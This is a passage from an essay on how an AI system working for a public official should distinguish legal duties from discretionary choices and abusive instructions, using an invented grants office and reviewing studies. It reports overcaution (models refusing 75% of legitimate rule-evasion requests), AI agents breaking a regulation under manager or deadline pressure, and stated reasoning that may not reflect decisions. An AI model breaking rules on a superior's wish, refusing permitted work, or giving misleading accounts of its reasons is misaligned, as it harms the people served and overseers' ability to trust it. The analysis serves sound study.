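The separation of powers matters much less for an AI system. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April 2026, it was wary of "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An AI system that works for the department is not part of another branch of government. It works under someone else's authority, as a civil servant does, and its objections intrude no more than a civil servant's would. If its objection reflects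 the developer's preferences, however, a private company is intervening, and it has a weaker claim to do so than a court.

When judges decline to review an official's choice because the law supplies no standard, an AI system should not object to that choice either. If Congress provides a lump sum without a rule for dividing it among good programs, neither the judge nor the system can find one in the law, so a system that objects to the division is relying on its own preferences.

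Unlike a court, an AI system can repeat one judgment in thousands of cases on the same morning. If a widely used model wrongly treats a preference for rural applicants as bias, every office that relies on it loses a lawful choice. Unquestioning obedience can do harm on the same scale, because an official who wants to disqualify 3,000 opponents no longer needs many willing clerks. But a system that handles every application can also make some abuses easier to find, since it can detect when critics lose more often than supporters with similar cases.

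### One grants office, four instructions

The following example is an illustration, with an invented office and statute. A state agency gives money to public libraries under two programs. Under the first, it "shall" pay each library $3 for every resident of its town. Under the second, the director "may" award 20 repair grants among libraries whose buildings have failed an inspection, and she must give the unsuccessful applicants written reasons. Sixty libraries qualify. An AI system prepares the payments and letters, and the director gives it four instructions:

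1. Pay Milltown, which has 4,200 residents, its $12,600.
2. Give repair grants to these 20 libraries, because they serve the poorest towns.
3. Give repair grants to these 20 libraries, and don't bother with reasons.
4. Remove every library whose chair signed the public letter against the governor.

The system can respond to each in six ways. A written direction here means a signed order to proceed despite an objection, like the one a British permanent secretary can demand.

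| Response | Pay the formula grant | Choose among qualified applicants | Choose without reasons | Exclude applicants for their politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Yes | Yes | After she gives reasons | No |
| Ask for reasons | No need, as the law requires the payment | No need, as she has given them | Yes, first | Only to check what she meant |
| Record | The payment and the population figure | The choice and her reasons | The question and her answer | The exact instruction |
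| Require a written direction | No | No | If the law is doubtful and she insists | No, a signature cannot make it lawful |
| Escalate | Only if someone blocks the payment | No | To the agency's lawyer, if she insists | To the body that the law names |
| Refuse | No, refusing would break the duty | No | If the duty is plain and she still gives no reasons | Yes |

Milltown's payment depends on its population and requires no judgment about the library's merits. If the population figure is 20 years old, the system should flag that before it pays. It should not delay the money on the grounds that Milltown wastes its budget.

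The second instruction may be the hardest for a capable system to accept. If its analysis shows that a different 20 buildings are more dangerous, it can tell the director so once, clearly, before she decides. The statute lets her choose among all 60, and she has a sensible reason for her choice, so demanding a written direction would treat an ordinary policy disagreement as wrongdoing.

The director may have given the third instruction because she is in a hurry, in which case a short question would solve the problem. It would be a mistake for the system to help her by writing 40 plausible explanations for the losing libraries, because those letters would give reasons that nobody had relied on. If she insists that no reasons are needed, the system should ask the agency's lawyer, who might think that a published list of scores satisfies the statute. A written direction would then let the grants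 go ahead while recording who took the legal risk, and a court could later order proper reasons. If the lawyer agrees that the statute plainly requires reasons, the system should not send letters without them.

The fourth instruction is unlawful on its face, because the director is using a repair program to punish people for their opinions. The system should decline to remove the libraries, tell her so, and keep processing the other applications. It should not pretend to comply while leaving the libraries on the list, since deceiving her would abuse its own position. It should not email reporters or the police on its own initiative. Forethought suggests that systems automatically flag suspicious behavior to oversight bodies, but a legislature should decide in advance what they report and to whom.

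A director who knows about this rule would probably phrase her instruction differently. She might write "Remove applicants 7, 19 and 42", and the system might notice that all three chairs signed the letter. That is reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove the instruction is unlawful. If the system asks why, she might answer that their inspection reports have expired. The system can check whether that is true and whether she has kept any of the governor's supporters whose reports have also expired. If she has applied the expiry rule to everyone, the system should comply and record the reason. If only the critics lost their places, it should hold those three removals and escalate.

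### Why most alarms would be false

A detector faces disguised instructions like that one much more often than blunt ones, and a hypothetical calculation shows why a system should rarely refuse on suspicion. Suppose 1 instruction in 1,000 is abusive, and a detector catches 95% of the abusive instructions (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 98% of the proper ones (its specificity).

Out of 100,000 instructions, 100 are abusive and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 are proper, but it wrongly flags 2% of those, or 1,998. It therefore raises 2,093 alarms, and only 95 of them are right:

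95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

Although the detector looks accurate, it raises about 21 false alarms for each correct one, because proper instructions are so much more common than abusive ones. If the system refused at every alarm, it would block 1,998 lawful choices to stop 95 abuses. By the earlier comparison of harms, refusal would be worthwhile only if carrying out an abusive instruction did more than 21 times as much damage as blocking a proper one. That might be true of stopping a prisoner's medicine or firing a weapon, but it is very unlikely to be true of a library grant, which a court or the agency can usually correct later.

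Asking a question takes far less of officials' time. If each answer took five minutes, all 2,093 alarms would take about 174 hours. The answers also provide a second test. Suppose checking them clears 90% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 10% of the real ones. About 200 false alarms and 86 real ones would remain, so roughly 30% of the remaining alarms would be right. That is high enough to justify having a person review those cases, but not to justify having a machine block them all, since most would be lawful.

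The result depends heavily on the assumed rates, and nobody knows the real ones. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1 proper instruction in 1,000, nearly half of its alarms would be right. If 1 instruction in 20 were abusive, as might happen in an office already under investigation, the original detector would be right about 71% of the time when it raised an alarm. Officials would also learn which phrases set off the detector and avoid them, so it would catch a smaller share of abuses over time, while honest officials who had never thought about the detector would keep triggering false alarms.

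The calculation does not apply to an explicit order to exclude the governor's critics, because the system can recognize the abuse from the instruction alone. It does suggest reserving written directions for a few cases. A director who had to sign one for every alarm would soon sign them without reading them. British permanent secretaries used to ask for so few that auditors and members of Parliament could read each one.

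## What experiments show about models, rules and discretion

The error rates in the false-alarm calculation were hypothetical because no published study appears to have measured the real ones. To measure them, a researcher would have to give current models many instructions from officials, some lawful and some not, and count how often the models wrongly refused or wrongly complied. Existing experiments cover parts of the problem, such as whether models apply legal rules more rigidly than judges do, and whether an AI agent breaks a rule when a manager wants it to.

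### Discretion in training

Developers train chatbots partly on the choices of annotators, people who are shown two answers to the same question and asked which is better. Annotators usually get few instructions. Some developers also write principles, such as "be helpful" or "reject cruelty", but somebody still has to choose when two principles favor different answers. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how annotators use this freedom, borrowing from Hart's and Dworkin's work on judges.

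They first work out which of the two answers each principle favors. The principles are then in one of three states:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other answer.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favor different answers.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer.

A consensus leaves the annotator nothing to decide, so Buyl and colleagues call it arbitrary when she goes against one. To measure this, they write Pref = 1 for a preference for the second answer, −1 for the first, and 0 for neither. If the annotator *a* and a principle *c* disagree, multiplying their two numbers gives −1. Her discretion arbitrariness (DA) is:

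DA(*a*) = Pr( Pref*ₐ* × Pref*꜀* = −1 for some principle *c* | consensus, and Pref*ₐ* ≠ 0 )

In words, it is the share of consensus cases in which she disagrees with a principle, leaving out cases where she has no preference.

Suppose a county office wants a chatbot to answer letters and has two principles, "be accurate" and "be brief". One annotator compares six pairs of replies.

| Pair | Be accurate | Be brief | State | Annotator | Effect on her score |
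|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Consensus | 1 | Counts, and she agrees |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Consensus | −1 | Counts, and she disagrees |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | Consensus | −1 | Counts, and she agrees |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | Consensus | 0 | None, as she has no preference |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | Conflict | 1 | None |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | Indifference | −1 | None |

Three pairs count and she goes against the consensus in one of them, so her arbitrariness is 1/3, or about 33%.

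Buyl and colleagues applied the measure to two public datasets of human choices, using 21 principles from an earlier project. Where there was a consensus among the principles, the human annotators went against it in 28.9% of cases in a dataset from Anthropic and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of all pairs.

The annotators had not been working from these 21 principles, which the researchers applied to their choices afterwards, so 28.9% is not the rate at which people broke the rules. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which answer each principle favored, so the human figures partly measure how often people disagree with GPT-4o. When GPT-4o was itself tested as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but it was mostly agreeing with its own judgments. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which also affects the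 scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (9.3% and 6.9%) and DeepSeek-V3 (15.6% and 7.7%), which, like GPT-4o, are now old models.

For every two principles that conflicted, the researchers counted how often an annotator sided with each, and used the counts to rank all the principles. They then compared annotators by the share of pairs of principles they ranked in opposite orders. A scoring model trained directly on the human choices in Anthropic's dataset stayed close to the humans, reversing 14.3% of pairs. But when the researchers used that scoring model to train a small Llama-3 chatbot, the chatbot reversed 71.2%, no better than the 69.0% before training. So an agency that trained a model on its best officials' decisions should check whether the model weighs competing aims as they do.

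Whether principles agree, conflict or favor no particular response doesn't determine whether an official has a fixed duty or a discretionary choice. Dworkin thought that principles have to be weighed against each other, but the law often imposes a duty even when good principles conflict. When a deed looks forged, "follow the recording statute" and "don't assist fraud" favor different responses, yet a Florida clerk still has to record it. A model that treated every conflict between its principles as room for judgment would get this case wrong. The measure can show how far annotators depart from a list of principles, but not whether a statute gave anyone a choice.

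### Are models more rigid than judges?

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges from an earlier experiment. Each judge had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and law students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. They concluded that GPT-4o was "formalist", meaning that it decided by legal rules and set other considerations aside.

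A later experiment gave human judges and AI models a dispute over which jurisdiction's law applied. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. The judges were somewhat more likely to follow the law when it was a firm rule than when it was a loose standard, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the AI showed no such difference.

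The largest comparison is Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The humans balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the particular case, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Requiring the models to give reasons or showing them precedents had little effect.

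Rigidity is mostly a virtue when the law imposes a fixed duty. A clerk who recorded deeds sooner for people she pitied would break the Texas rule on the order of filing, and these models seem less prone to that error than people are. But a discretionary choice often requires attention to the person's circumstances. Suppose a statute lets an official waive a late fee for "good cause", and her office normally requires a doctor's letter. A widow asks for a waiver because the deadline fell on the day of her husband's funeral. An official who refused only because there was no doctor's letter would be fettering her discretion. A model told to follow the law might make the same mistake, and one told to be fair might waive fees that the statute does not allow anyone to waive.

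Katz and Zamir found that the models became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict judges' decisions rather than make their own. A government that instructs its systems to predict court rulings may therefore get different answers from one that lets them use their own judgment, even with the same model. The models also varied much less from one decision to the next than people did, so any misreading of the law would be more consistent too.

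A model can apply a rule rigidly without interpreting it reliably. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested models on how an ordinary English speaker would understand a legal text, a question that American courts often ask. Changing the format of the question could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and the models' answers matched human judgments only weakly to moderately. One federal appeals judge has asked a model a question of this kind, whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

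The results are compatible, because a model could apply a clear rule consistently and still interpret an unclear word inconsistently. It might then be reliable in a case like Kendall's, where the statute required him to credit a fixed sum, but unreliable in one like Rives's, where the outcome depended on whether "property" included land.

In these experiments, each model received a set of facts and a dispute to decide. It was not acting as an official, and no superior wanted a particular answer. The experiments offer good evidence that the tested models, which developers have since replaced, had trouble combining rules with individual circumstances. They offer little evidence on whether a system could tell that an instruction was an abuse.

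### Different models notice different parts of a policy

An agency that changes its AI supplier may also change how it reads policy. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the same checklists and asked them to score AI policies on five dimensions: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and economic resilience. The researchers used 91 model policies, then tested the results on 883 more documents.

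One document was a Biden administration rule, later revoked by the Trump administration, on which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems. ChatGPT and Claude identified the rule's cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits. Grok treated it mainly as an export control and missed the safety and oversight provisions. Across the dataset, ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognize that a policy had several goals.

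This could matter for finding duties, because provisions on audits and compliance tend to say what somebody "shall" do. An official who relied on a summary that left them out might think she had more freedom than the law gives her. But the study measured how much weight models gave each theme, not whether they identified obligations correctly. A model that gave most of its weight to national security might still have answered correctly if asked what the rule required.

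Carvão and colleagues cannot tell how much of the difference between models comes from training data, product design or hidden instructions. They do not claim that each model has a fixed outlook, and they warn that an update could change a model's behavior. They sensibly recommend that agencies record which model and version they used, how they prompted it and how they checked the results.

### When the company wants the cheaper supplier

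The most detailed test of rule-breaking under pressure is in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), which had twelve language models act as Penny, a purchasing assistant at a simulated company. An employee asked Penny to choose a toner cartridge supplier. The two suppliers with an environmental certificate charged at least $5,200, delivered slowly and offered lower quality. The three without one charged as little as $2,800. Penny also had instructions to keep costs down.

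The researchers described an environmental regulation to Penny in three ways. One version said it "requires" certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. Another was neutral and said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases. The third said that certified suppliers were not mandatory, but that using uncertified ones might cost the company extra. Some prompts also described a fine, ranging from $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit to $7,200 with a "likely" one. Each model made the choice 25 times under each combination.

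The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier, in percent.

| Model | Required, no fine | Required, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Not mandatory, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 18 |
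| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 | 27 |

Nearly every model followed a plain command when nobody mentioned a penalty. A small fine made several of them less obedient. Gemini 3 Flash's obedience fell the most, but it returned to 100% when the fine was large. The researchers compare this to a study of daycare centers, where a fine for collecting children late led more parents to come late because it felt like a price. Gemini's behavior also resembles that of the AI henchman O'Keefe and colleagues describe, since it broke the rule when the fine was small.

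Pressure from inside the company also had large effects. When the prompt included a manager's authorization to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A board policy of cutting costs lowered five models' compliance to between 0% and 4%, whatever the fine. An urgent deadline had the largest effect, cutting every model's compliance to 9% or less when the fine was small and the prompt used the neutral wording. Adding an instruction to obey all laws "regardless of user request" raised compliance, but only Qwen's recovered fully.

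These results are alarming, but they are weaker evidence about official duties than they seem. Okamoto and colleagues counted every choice of an uncertified supplier as non-compliance, even when the prompt said that certification was not mandatory, which in law would make the choice discretionary. The headline range of 43.5% to 89.5% compliance across the twelve models combines all three wordings, so part of the recorded non-compliance is models using a freedom they had been given.

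This changes how some of the scores should be read. Qwen bought from a certified supplier every time in all four columns, so the table gives no evidence that it distinguished a binding rule from a non-binding one. It may have been avoiding the risk of a fine. The certificate cost at least $2,400 extra, which is worth paying if the chance of a $7,200 fine is above one in three. Gemini's lowest score, 18% in the last column, came from purchases that were allowed. Its real failure was in the second column, where the rule was binding and Gemini followed it only 34% of the time.

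The tests of managers and boards also used the neutral wording rather than the command. They show that a superior's wishes can overcome a vaguely stated rule, but not how often a superior could get an agent to break a duty plainly stated in its instructions, which matters more for an official's assistant.

Some of the results are encouraging for oversight. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning, so someone reading the logs could have found most of them. When an employee asked a neutral question such as "can you double-check that?", agents that had broken the rule often corrected themselves, and those that had followed it usually kept their answer. GLM was an exception, as it tended to abandon correct answers over time and persist in its violations.

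An auditor could use logs to find violations but should not treat the reasons in them as proof of why a model acted as it did. Mistral Small and Qwen were the two models most likely to leave the regulation out of their reasoning, yet they were among the four most compliant. Posner also warned in his lecture that a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its decision.

Ten of the twelve models were open-weights, meaning companies can download and run them themselves. The other two were Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The study tested no Claude model. Each individual result has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way.

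Other tests use actual laws. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave agents harmless-sounding requests that could lead them to break European Union law, then checked their actions against a list of violations backed by citations. The test was run with and without the relevant legal text in the agent's instructions, which helps distinguish overlooking a law from ignoring it, two failures that need different remedies. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), which covers US copyright law, warns that agents tend to put finishing the task ahead of legal limits. Both test whether an agent stays within the law when nobody has told it to break the law, so neither includes an official who insists on a violation.

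### Refusing too much

Models can also err in the other direction. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 model configurations from seven families on requests for help getting around rules that nobody should have to follow. Some of the rules came from an illegitimate authority, some were deeply unjust or absurd, and others allowed a justified exception in the case at hand. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, even when helping posed no separate danger. They engaged with the reason the rule did not deserve obedience in 57.5% of cases, but often refused anyway.

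The wording of the requests may explain much of the difference between this result and Penny's readiness to buy from uncertified suppliers. Someone who asks for help evading a rule makes it clear that the rule exists and that she wants to break it, which an employee who asks for toner by Friday does not. Okamoto and colleagues found a similar contrast within their own experiment. With the neutral wording and a small fine, GPT-OSS still chose a certified supplier 67% of the time when an employee bluntly overruled the regulation, but only 9% of the time when the employee mentioned an urgent deadline.

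If that explanation is right, a model may refuse too much and too little in the same office. It might refuse to help a director who openly asks whether she can waive the usual application deadline, although the statute lets her, and then help a colleague who hides an unlawful exclusion in a list of application numbers. Nobody has tested this directly. The people in *Blind Refusal* wanted to escape rules that others had imposed on them, whereas an official with discretion may have the legal power to make the exception. The study also judged rules by whether they deserved obedience, but a public servant may have to apply a rule she considers absurd.

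The test that comes closest to covering the abuse of public power is *PowerBench* (October 2026), which measures how much models help a user who wants to shift power. It also checks whether that help depends on the user's nationality, the language of the request, who would be affected, and whether the user is a person or an AI agent. These comparisons could reveal favoritism that a count of refusals would miss. A model that helped one country's official weaken a court but refused the same request from another country's official would not be applying a consistent rule.

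A test of whether a model helps people shift power only partly measures whether it helps them abuse discretion. A shift in power can be lawful, as when a mayor persuades the council to give her control of the schools. Many abuses also shift hardly any power. For example, a clerk who closes the counter to spite a rival's lawyer gains no power by doing so.

### How officials treat a machine's advice

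Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, two public administration scholars, ran the best-known experiments on whether officials adopt a machine's advice without thinking, which is called automation bias. Their 2023 paper, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned.

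In the first of three experiments in the Netherlands, 605 people made a decision with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, confirmed this. It also found that people followed advice more often when it fit a stereotype about a group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

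The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment were also no more inclined to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert, and they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made them more careful. The Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal.

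These results are a good reason not to assume that officials will follow whatever a machine recommends. They also suggest that human oversight can be biased in a way that is hard to detect. If a reviewer accepts a system's recommendation to refuse benefits when the applicant belongs to a group she distrusts, but questions it for other applicants, her file will show that she sometimes disagreed with the system. Those disagreements will look like real judgment even though she relied on an irrelevant factor.

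The experiments compared an algorithm with a human expert, so they could not show whether people trusted both too much. The advice was a simple prediction, while a current language model can produce pages of argument and answer objections. The researchers also did not compare cases where the law fixed the answer with cases where the official had a choice, and uncritical acceptance could amount to fettering only in the second kind.

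### What a direct test would need

Each of these studies leaves out part of the problem. A direct test could use matched pairs of instructions that differ only in a legally important detail. For example, one statute would say that the director "shall" pay every qualifying library, and the other that she "may". In both cases, the director would tell the system to leave out a library that has wasted its budget. The system should object under the first statute and comply under the second. A system that objected both times, or complied both times, would not be distinguishing duties from choices.

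Testing how models handle abuses would require pairs of cases in which the statute and the instruction stayed the same and only the file changed. In one version, the file would show that the director had removed every library with an expired inspection report, and in the other that she had spared the governor's supporters. Some files should be incomplete, as real ones often are. Lawyers would have to agree on the right answers beforehand, and none of the tested models should serve as the judge. The test should also include doubtful cases, where the right response is to ask a question or refer the matter to someone else.

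The test would also need many lawful instructions to measure a low rate of wrongful refusal. If a model wrongly refuses none of 25 lawful instructions, its true rate of wrongful refusal could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the test would need about 3,000 lawful instructions, and the model would have to wrongly refuse none of them.
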